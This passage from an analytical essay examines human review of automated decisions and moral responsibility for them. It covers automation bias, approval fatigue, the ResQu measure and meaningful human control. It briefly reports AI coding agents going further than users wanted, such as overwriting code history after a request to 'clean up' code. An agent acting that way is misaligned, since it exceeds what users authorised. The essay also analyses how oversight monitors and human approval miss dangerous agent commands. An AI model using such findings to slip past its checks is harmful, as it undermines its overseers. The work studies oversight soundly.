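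Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had one substantial power, to reject the algorithm altogether, and the small adjustment persuaded them not to use that power. They benefited because the algorithm forecast better than they did, but a company could attach the same two-point slider to a poor algorithm and might win acceptance for it in the same way. If the teacher's name then appears on each forecast as its reviewer, parents may hold the teacher responsible for a number that was 18 points from what the teacher believed.

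## Whether a reviewing person changes the outcome

Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues could change each forecast by only two points. Other reviewers have full power to overrule a machine but change very little because they almost always agree with it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a way to measure how much of a decision comes from the person.

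### The reviewer's share of a decision

The measure uses entropy, which is the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit because both outcomes are equally likely, while a toss of a coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to 0. For two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the final decision. In its simple form, the person's share is:

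H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the decision before learning the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the recommendation always predicts the decision, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If it doesn't help predict the decision, the share is 1. Douer and Meyer call this the person's causal responsibility, but "causal share" is a less misleading name because it measures influence, not duty or blame.

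Suppose a benefits office's software recommends paying half of all requests and refusing the other half, and its employees, unlike DWP's, see the recommendation. If an employee follows 97% of the recommendations of each kind, the final decisions also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 97% accuracy, which leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty, so the employee's share is about 0.19. If the employee follows 80% of the recommendations, the share is about 0.72. The employee changes 3% of decisions in the first case and 20% in the second, so the share is not the proportion of decisions changed.

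A high share doesn't mean that the employee's judgement is good. Suppose the software is wrong in 20% of cases, equally often for both kinds of recommendation. One employee overrules it in exactly those cases and gets every decision right. Another overrules it in a random 20% of cases and gets 68% right, which is worse than the software alone. Both have a share of 0.72. An employee who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would have a share of 0, because the recommendation would still predict every decision.

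The measure also fails when the machine always recommends the same thing. If the software recommends payment every time, an observer learns nothing from its recommendation, so H(Z|Y) equals H(Z) and the share is 1, even if the employee refuses only one request in a thousand. Approval prompts have this form, since the agent always proposes to go ahead. Douer and Meyer's full formula also includes the information the machine gathered and how the machine analysed it, which helps if somebody has recorded both.

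Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added measures for single past events. One scores how reasonable an action was, given what the person knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0 the more expected value they give up. This would distinguish the informed employee from the one who draws lots, but somebody has to put a value on each outcome, and the score changes with the units they choose. Douer and Meyer also warn that the original measure assumes stable behaviour, so a reviewer who tires during the day needs separate scores for the morning and afternoon.

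### When a share of zero is right

A good reviewer may have a small share because the machine is better at the task. Douer and Meyer modelled a rational person who combines their own evidence with a machine's classification. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling two kinds of case apart, the person's share fell below 20%. The share rose if the person's values for the outcomes differed greatly from those built into the machine, because the person then had reason to disregard its advice. The share was the same whether the system waited for approval or went ahead unless stopped, because the model leaves out time and so cannot represent a reviewer who is absent.

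*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that one of 30 milk containers is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor gives this signal for a container that still holds milk, and the detergent ruins the milk.

Douer and colleagues estimated that 99.975% of the alerts were correct. Even when the operator suspected a false alert, the container was empty 99.8% of the time. Going to check the container cost 750 shekels in lost production if it was empty, and flushing it cost 5,040 shekels if it was full. When the operator suspected a false alert, the expected cost was about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing. The best policy was always to follow the alert, so the operator's causal share was zero.

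They then described such a loss to five people at the factory. The control-room operator thought that the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held the operator responsible. Five opinions from one factory are weak evidence of a general tendency, but the shift supervisor's view had some merit. The supervisor in the story had filled the container half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation leaves this out because it allows only two responses, flushing and going to look. But the operator would have had to call about nearly 3,900 alerts a month to prevent one loss. A screen showing when staff last filled each container would have helped the operator identify the one alert worth a call.

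### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make people less careful as the machine gets better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on human judgement and AI, describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with an AI's help. Recruiters given a better AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. Improving a machine can therefore make the joint result worse if the reviewer's loss of effort outweighs the machine's improvement. The review also cites radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, and other research in which people discounted an AI that was right. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

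A reviewer who sees the machine's answer before forming a view is more likely to agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Hiding the score, as DWP does, prevents this.

Errors are also hard to catch when they are rare. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and a careful reviewer notices 90% of the wrong ones but also objects to 2% of the right ones. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 9 errors and make about 200 mistaken objections. A reviewer who learns that nearly all their objections are mistaken has good reason to object less, and will then miss more real errors.

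Approval fatigue adds to this, because each review uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Software scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk, let the low-scoring ones run and sent the rest to the reviewer. A strict threshold tired the reviewer out, and a lax one let dangerous actions run without review. The best result lay in between:

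| Reviews before fatigue begins | Actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that got through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the fatigue the simulation assumes, and that no people took part. The simulated reviewer never recovers, so a real one who took breaks could usefully review more. The set of actions was also unusually difficult, since 83 of the 125 needed approval or should not have run. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, showing the reviewer everything would waste even more attention. But showing only some actions requires software that can tell harmless ones from dangerous ones, and Turan's software could not catch every dangerous action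 without also flagging nearly every safe one.

Reviewers may not agree on what an error is. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the same actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

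### Losing the practice

A break can relieve fatigue, but it can't prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control. When a plant runs automatically, the operator's remaining jobs are to monitor it and to take over if it goes wrong, which requires diagnosing the fault and steadying the process by hand. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, and automation takes away the occasions for using them. The people who supervise the first automated plants learned the work by hand, but their successors may never learn it that way.

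In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user must finish a task while also judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who use automated systems for a long time think less critically and become less alert to anomalies.

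They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users tend to approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes and train the next model on them, it will produce more such summaries, and users will scrutinise them even less.

This is a position paper, and the loop is a hypothesis. Some of the evidence comes from people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Using a chatbot this way takes away practice at writing, but it is weak evidence about how people supervise an agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authorisation for actions in the middle of a plan. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not whether people get worse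 at it over months of use. Finding that out would require a long study of the same reviewers.

### People and AI together

Even an alert and skilled reviewer can make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to reviewers.

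Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended mostly on which of them was stronger. When people were better alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, for two tasks with very different results:

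| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. In the hotel review case, people changed the outcome but on balance made it worse. Giving a reviewer more influence over the outcome doesn't improve it if the reviewer's judgment is worse than the machine's.

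The type of task mattered too. Combinations performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, and 0.19 better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence level made no significant difference.

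These averages cover very different experiments, and most of the variation is unexplained. The baseline is also demanding, because an organisation has to choose between the person and the machine before it knows which will do better. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect, which might have meant that newer systems were easier to work with.

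Later work does not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain undetected errors.

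The newer analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only 3 of the earlier experiments had tried a fixed division of this kind. The newer analysis also found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers, contrary to the earlier result. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, but they suggest giving the person a part of the decision that the machine does badly instead of asking them for a second opinion on all of it.

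A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they stop the one decision in a thousand that would do great harm. Researchers can test this by planting such a decision and checking whether reviewers stop it.

### A planted command

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would replace approval prompts by default in new sessions on several plans, letting safe actions run and blocking risky ones. To support the change, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company.

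The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text was different. Anthropic then compared each tester's answer with what the automated check did with the same command. The two totals and the two kinds of disagreement that it reported fix the rest of this table:

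| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the check alone. This assumes the testers would behave the same way with the check in place, but automation bias might make them less careful.

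The testers also stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. A second reviewer is most useful when their mistakes differ from the first one's, but the testers missed most of what the check missed.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the planted command, and people who click through prompts quickly may also be the ones who reach the fiftieth. Fatigue also cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them early in a session.

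The rarity of dangerous requests may explain more. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even when the prompt gave only a short description. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to look for danger, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The people and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

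### How far to trust the figures

The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and someone who approves a destructive command in a disposable test environment may be right not to worry. Programmers working on their own company's database would probably stop more than 13.6% of the commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones can be harder to recognise, especially when a prompt shows a command but not its effect.

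The check may also do well when the danger is clear. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance by treating a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite its history. Users may judge such cases better because they know what they meant. Anthropic therefore called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

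The August comparison leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. The earlier article reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but Anthropic gives no such figure for the testers or for the check in the August comparison.

Anthropic built the check, commissioned the comparison and published it to support a product change that lets its agent run for longer. According to the developer Simon Willison, its staff had already said in public that the main risks were far lower with the check than with the average human reviewer, so the company was committed to the conclusion before outsiders could see the evidence. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. These problems don't make the 89% to 13.6% gap likely to disappear in an independent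 study, but they are a reason to want such a study before relying on the size of the gap.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These results are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so a mode's percentage would be lower if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions.

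### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

In everyday use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts for single actions and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may well, since a plan is in ordinary language and describes something they care about.

But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, prefer another method or forgot to mention something. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do. If 97% of commands are harmless, a user who approves 97% of them could be making no mistakes, and one who rejects 39% of plans could still be approving every dangerous one. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant equally serious dangers in plans and in single commands. Anthropic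 planted them only in commands.

An agent can take wrong steps even when its plan is sound. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But a plan to "remove unused files" doesn't show whether the agent will misjudge which files are unused.

Many users had already reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some time, 62% had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with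 the prompts off.

For these users, the realistic alternative to the automated check is often no review. The experiment's 13.6% therefore overstates what manual approval achieves for them, because it counts only commands that a person saw. The experiment is also a poor guide to experienced users who approve actions automatically but keep watch and interrupt, because the testers had to answer prompts rather than follow the agent's work.

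### Who has authority when software approves

A user who lets the automated check approve actions still decides what the agent is for. The check treats an action as unauthorised unless the user's own words allow it. Users can specify which outside services they trust, add kinds of action to block and write exceptions. Administrators can fix the setting for a whole organisation or forbid automatic approval.

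On this view, people trade authority over single cases for authority over the rules, as DWP's officials do when they set a threshold and leave individual requests to others. This may give them more control, because a rule against deleting shared data applies to the five-hundredth action as it did to the first. Anthropic's testers could refuse each action, but this gave them little control, since they approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

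However, most users did not write the rules. Anthropic supplied more than twenty blocking rules by default, as well as instructions for interpreting users' consent that users cannot edit. Someone who never opens the settings has accepted the company's view of what is dangerous. While it is on, the check also suspends very broad permissions that users granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python program. This probably makes users safer, but it replaces a choice they had recorded with Anthropic's judgement.

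Automatic approval can also leave people knowing less about what the agent does. Even an inattentive user sees commands in approval prompts and may learn something about how the agent works. When the automatic check misses a dangerous action, no prompt appears, so the user finds out from the damage or a log. Until then, they have no reason to change the rule that let the action through.

Bainbridge's problem recurs when the software returns control to the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can make no progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the agent has repeatedly tried actions that were blocked as dangerous, and the user who must judge the next one may not have reviewed a command for weeks.

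More automation can also mean more opportunities for harm. In the experiment, testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If automatic approval led people to run agents so much more that dangerous attempts rose eightfold, about as many dangerous commands would get through as with human review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase, though longer and more ambitious tasks may involve more risky actions per completed change.

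Which case is more convincing depends on whether anyone can use the authority that remains. An organisation whose engineers write the rules, read the logs and change the rules when they miss something can have more control than it had with prompts. An individual who accepted the default still has the authority to switch it off with a keyboard shortcut, but control over which actions run has mostly passed to Anthropic's software.

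Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Turan's simulation supports saving attention for such cases, but a person who reviews only a few of them gets little practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI, take turns at reviewing, and record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also want a reviewer who does not benefit from an approval, which is impossible when the only person there is the user who wants the task finished.

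They also propose occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output, as Anthropic did in its experiment. This would give reviewers practice at finding errors and show their employer whether they still can. A reviewer who missed several could take a break or retrain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the scores to judge staff. Reviewers might then learn to recognise planted errors, which may differ from the ones an agent makes.

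## What makes human control meaningful

A reviewer who misses nearly every planted error still has the authority to refuse, and their name still goes on each decision. It may be unfair to hold the reviewer responsible for the errors, but hard to find anyone else to hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible. One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, the control a person needs to direct an automated system and fairly answer for what it does. Campaigners introduced the phrase in debates about autonomous weapons in the early 2010s, and philosophers later worked out what it might require.

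### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. This division depends on both the user and the manufacturer knowing what the product will do in normal use.

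Machines that learn while in use upset it. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings. The argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
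2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He adds the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he rules out the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. Nobody can punish a machine, and blaming the officer would mean blaming someone for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

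Matthias's second premise proves less than it seems to. The lift's manufacturer could not predict that particular wait, but it could predict that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes make errors, as Matthias points out. It could also have programmed the lift to answer every call within five minutes, whatever else it learned. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. It is not separate if choosing a machine's limits counts as a form of control over what it does.

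### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop that idea. They begin with a theory of how people control their own actions, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for an action even if their genes, brains and upbringing caused it. What matters is the kind of process that led to the action. A person has "guidance control" if that process meets two conditions:

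- **It responds to reasons.** In a wide enough range of circumstances, it leads the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them.
- **It is the person's own.** The person has taken responsibility for it, and understands that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street, know they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. They recognise a reason to act but cannot respond to it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process someone else implanted.

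Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew it was random and chose to rely on it. The toss is part of their own way of deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat an automated system as part of the process through which its designers and users act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to processes that include several people and a machine.

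### Tracking and tracing

The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system includes both the machine and its operators.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks a fact if, across a range of possible situations, it would register the fact when true and not when false. They describe a classifier that appeared to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal even when its answers were right.

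A system can satisfy the condition without being infallible, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be. It also doesn't have to handle every situation. A car that cannot safely deal with cyclists might still satisfy the condition on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This makes it possible to trace responsibility back to an earlier decision, as with a drunk driver who can no longer avoid a crash.

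Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's weaknesses and accept responsibility for how it is used. Programmers might know the weaknesses but assume that users will answer for how they use the system, while the users accept this responsibility but overestimate the system. Nobody then meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a real responsibility gap, even though everyone means well.

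They present each condition as necessary for meaningful human control, but do not claim that the two together are sufficient. A system under meaningful human control is not necessarily good, since it can respond faithfully to somebody's bad aims.

### A click, an absence and a late alarm

Nadia reviews the housing grant refusals that software proposes. The software has counted one applicant's insurance payout as regular income. A letter in the file explains the payout, but Nadia presses "confirm" without opening it, as she does with every file.

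The refusal fails the tracking condition because neither Nadia nor the software responded to a fact that should have changed the result. Her causal share in Douer and Meyer's sense is zero, since anyone who knows the software's proposal can predict her decision. If the software could recognise insurance payouts, the process might track the relevant facts well, but her click would still contribute nothing.

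Whether the refusal can be traced to Nadia depends on her situation. If she had time to read the file, knew that the software made such mistakes and knew that she was answerable, she is a suitable person to blame. If her employer gave her twenty seconds for each file, the manager who set that pace is a better candidate. But if the manager is counting on Nadia to catch the software's mistakes while Nadia assumes that it makes none, nobody meets the tracing condition, even though a person approved every refusal.

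Ivo designed the control software for a driverless airport train. He foresaw that the doors might close on the strap of a bag, so he programmed the train to stay at the platform whenever a sensor detects something between the doors. One night, while Ivo is asleep and nobody is watching, the doors close on a strap and the train stays at the platform.

The train responded to the relevant fact and to Ivo's reason for caring about it, which was that a moving train could drag a passenger along. It would have left if the doors had been clear. Ivo understands what the train can do and accepts that people may blame him if it hurts someone. Both conditions are met, although nobody made a decision that night. If Ivo had foreseen the danger and done nothing, the train would have failed the tracking condition, and any resulting accident would have been traceable to him.

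Jonas's car drives itself on the motorway. The manufacturer advertises that the car can complete whole trips without help but requires the driver to supervise it constantly, as in a scenario from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022). The car sounds an alarm two seconds before it reaches roadworks it cannot handle. Jonas grabs the wheel and hits a barrier.

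Jonas had his hands on the wheel when the car crashed, but he and the car together did not respond in time to an obvious reason to slow down. The crash may be traceable to the engineers who chose the timing of the alarm, if they understood how long drivers need to react and that they would be answerable. It may also be partly traceable to Jonas if he knew the car's limits and was watching a film, but it is harder to trace to him if the advertising gave him a false idea of those limits. A car that could stop safely by itself when the driver did not react might have met the tracking condition without Jonas's help.

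On this account, pressing a button is not sufficient for meaningful control, since Nadia pressed one on every case without controlling the outcome. Nor is it necessary, since Ivo controlled what happened without pressing anything. The campaigners who introduced the phrase were concerned with sufficiency. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), they denied that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, has control in any substantive sense.

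### Scoring a car

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure how well a vehicle meets the tracing condition. Assessors score everyone involved out of 5 on four aspects: how far they exert operational control, how far they are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. The vehicle's score for each aspect is the highest that anyone achieved, capped at its score for the previous aspect. Its score for the fourth aspect is the final result.

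A car that either a person or software can drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its result was 2 out of 5. Somebody was clearly operating it, but the people involved did not understand it or their own role well. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion in which eleven Dutch driving examiners made the related complaint that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars.

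However, the method takes the highest score for each aspect separately, so the car could get 5 out of 5 even though no single person meets the tracing condition. This could happen if an engineer scores 5 for understanding the system and 0 for understanding their responsibility, and the driver scores the reverse. To detect this, assessors would have to combine each person's scores before comparing people.

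### Whose reasons count

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving taxi to hurry because she believes her flight leaves at six, when it actually leaves at eight. Her belief and her wish to catch the flight are her motivating reason, the reason she acts on. But there is no normative reason to hurry, meaning no fact that counts in favour of it. The tracking condition does not specify which kind of reason the taxi should respond to.

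If meaningful human control is to support responsibility in the way guidance control does, a system has to track normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on a desire, so their behaviour closely follows their motivating reasons, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. Engineers would find motivating reasons easier to work with, because people can state what they want. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include motivating reasons, such as intentions, goals and plans, among those a vehicle should track, and arrange them on a scale from the driver's immediate intention to turn right to the distant aims of other people and institutions.

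On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. If a crash would do more harm than good, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to prevent it. A car that avoids the crash is responding to the reasons of all three, so we cannot tell from this which of them is in control or who should answer if the car fails.

The simplest solution is to use tracking to establish whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and to use only tracing to determine who is responsible. This gives up some writers' hope that people are responsible to the extent that a system follows their intentions, but that hope was doubtful anyway. A car that obeyed a driver who wanted to speed would track his intentions perfectly, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to follow the traffic rules set by public authorities.

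Neither condition specifies which reasons are relevant. People who disagree about whether a housing grant should favour families will also disagree about whether the software that awards it tracks the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept this and say that society has to decide such questions case by case.

### From a condition to a design

Engineers need more concrete guidance to build a system that "responds to the relevant moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that are closer to design requirements. One of their examples is software that scores recorded job interviews by the applicant's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score, and nobody receives an explanation of the results.

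| Property | What it would require of the hiring software |
|---|---|
| An explicit "moral operational design domain": the situations in which the system can work and also ought to | The employer states where the software may be used and which values it must respect there, such as avoiding discrimination and letting applicants decide how to present themselves |
| Compatible representations: people and software share a workable picture of the task and of each other's limits | Employer, applicants and software mean the same thing by "teamwork" or "creativity" |
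| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | A manager who has the final say also assesses applicants and does not merely sign off the list |
| Explicit links between what the software does and people who know they are responsible | A record shows who chose the software, the training data and the passing score |

The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only that a suitable person exists, because an outsider must also be able to find that person. It is also the easiest property to check, since this only takes looking for a record of who set the passing score.

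The first property is much harder to satisfy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the boundaries of a moral domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about values and many values cannot be measured. They want people, not software, to decide when a system may go beyond those boundaries, and they include not using AI at all as an option. Researchers from several disciplines developed the four properties through discussion and illustrated them with two imagined scenarios. The properties give a design team useful questions to ask, but they are not a tested standard.

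### Whether the gaps are real

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility for what such weapons do. Another proposal is that someone could agree in advance, as part of their job, to answer for whatever a machine does. For example, an airport could appoint a director who accepts responsibility for every accident involving Ivo's train.

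The director's promise would ensure that someone pays and resigns. But it would not make the director blameworthy for a fault they could not have discovered, and blameworthiness is the kind of responsibility Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. Similarly, someone who agrees to pay a friend's speeding fine settles the debt without becoming guilty of speeding.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four kinds of gap:

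- in **culpability**, when it is not fair to blame anyone;
- in **moral accountability**, when the people involved cannot understand and explain to others what their system did;
- in **public accountability**, when officials cannot explain it to a body entitled to an answer;
- in **active responsibility**, when people cannot meet their obligations to make the system work well.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If Nadia's employer compensated every applicant it wrongly refused, it might still be unable to explain the refusals to a court, and might go on making them. Having nobody to blame is also different from not knowing who is to blame. If one of forty engineers who worked on the software knowingly ignored the problem with insurance payouts, nobody could tell which one without records. Better records would solve this problem, but they would not help if every engineer had acted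 reasonably.

Complete gaps in culpability are probably rarer than Matthias suggested, because somebody usually chose to use the machine and could have found out that it was unreliable. Harm without a culprit is nothing new when everyone took reasonable care. In Matthias's own example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a twenty-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Gaps in active responsibility are more troubling because they exist before any harm occurs. If Nadia and her manager each rely on the other's judgement, applicants are at risk now, whoever is later found to be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore regard tracing mainly as a way to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm.

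### Safety and respect

People may want human control for reasons that have little to do with blame. One is safety, although less human control is sometimes safer. Abbink and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk, and that there may be a duty to replace human operators where machines protect people better. The tracking and tracing account is compatible with this because it doesn't require anyone to operate the machine.

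The tracking and tracing account accommodates concerns about respect less easily. Some people object to leaving certain decisions to machines, however well the machines decide, because a person's rights or a caring relationship is at stake. Suppose the housing software made no mistakes and its designer accepted full responsibility for it. An applicant might still feel wronged because the software refused her a home without any human considering her case. Tracking and tracing would both be satisfied, so if her complaint is justified, it must rest on something other than a lack of meaningful control as this account defines it.

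Sparrow later made a similar argument about war, claiming that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for the enemy combatants they are used against. The reply *Robots and Respect* (2016) contends that the weapons armies already accept are no different in this regard. The housing office could reply in the same way if it has long refused applicants by applying a fixed income limit, without anyone considering their circumstances. But that would show only that the old and new practices are equally acceptable or unacceptable, and the applicant could answer that both are disrespectful.

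### Effective oversight

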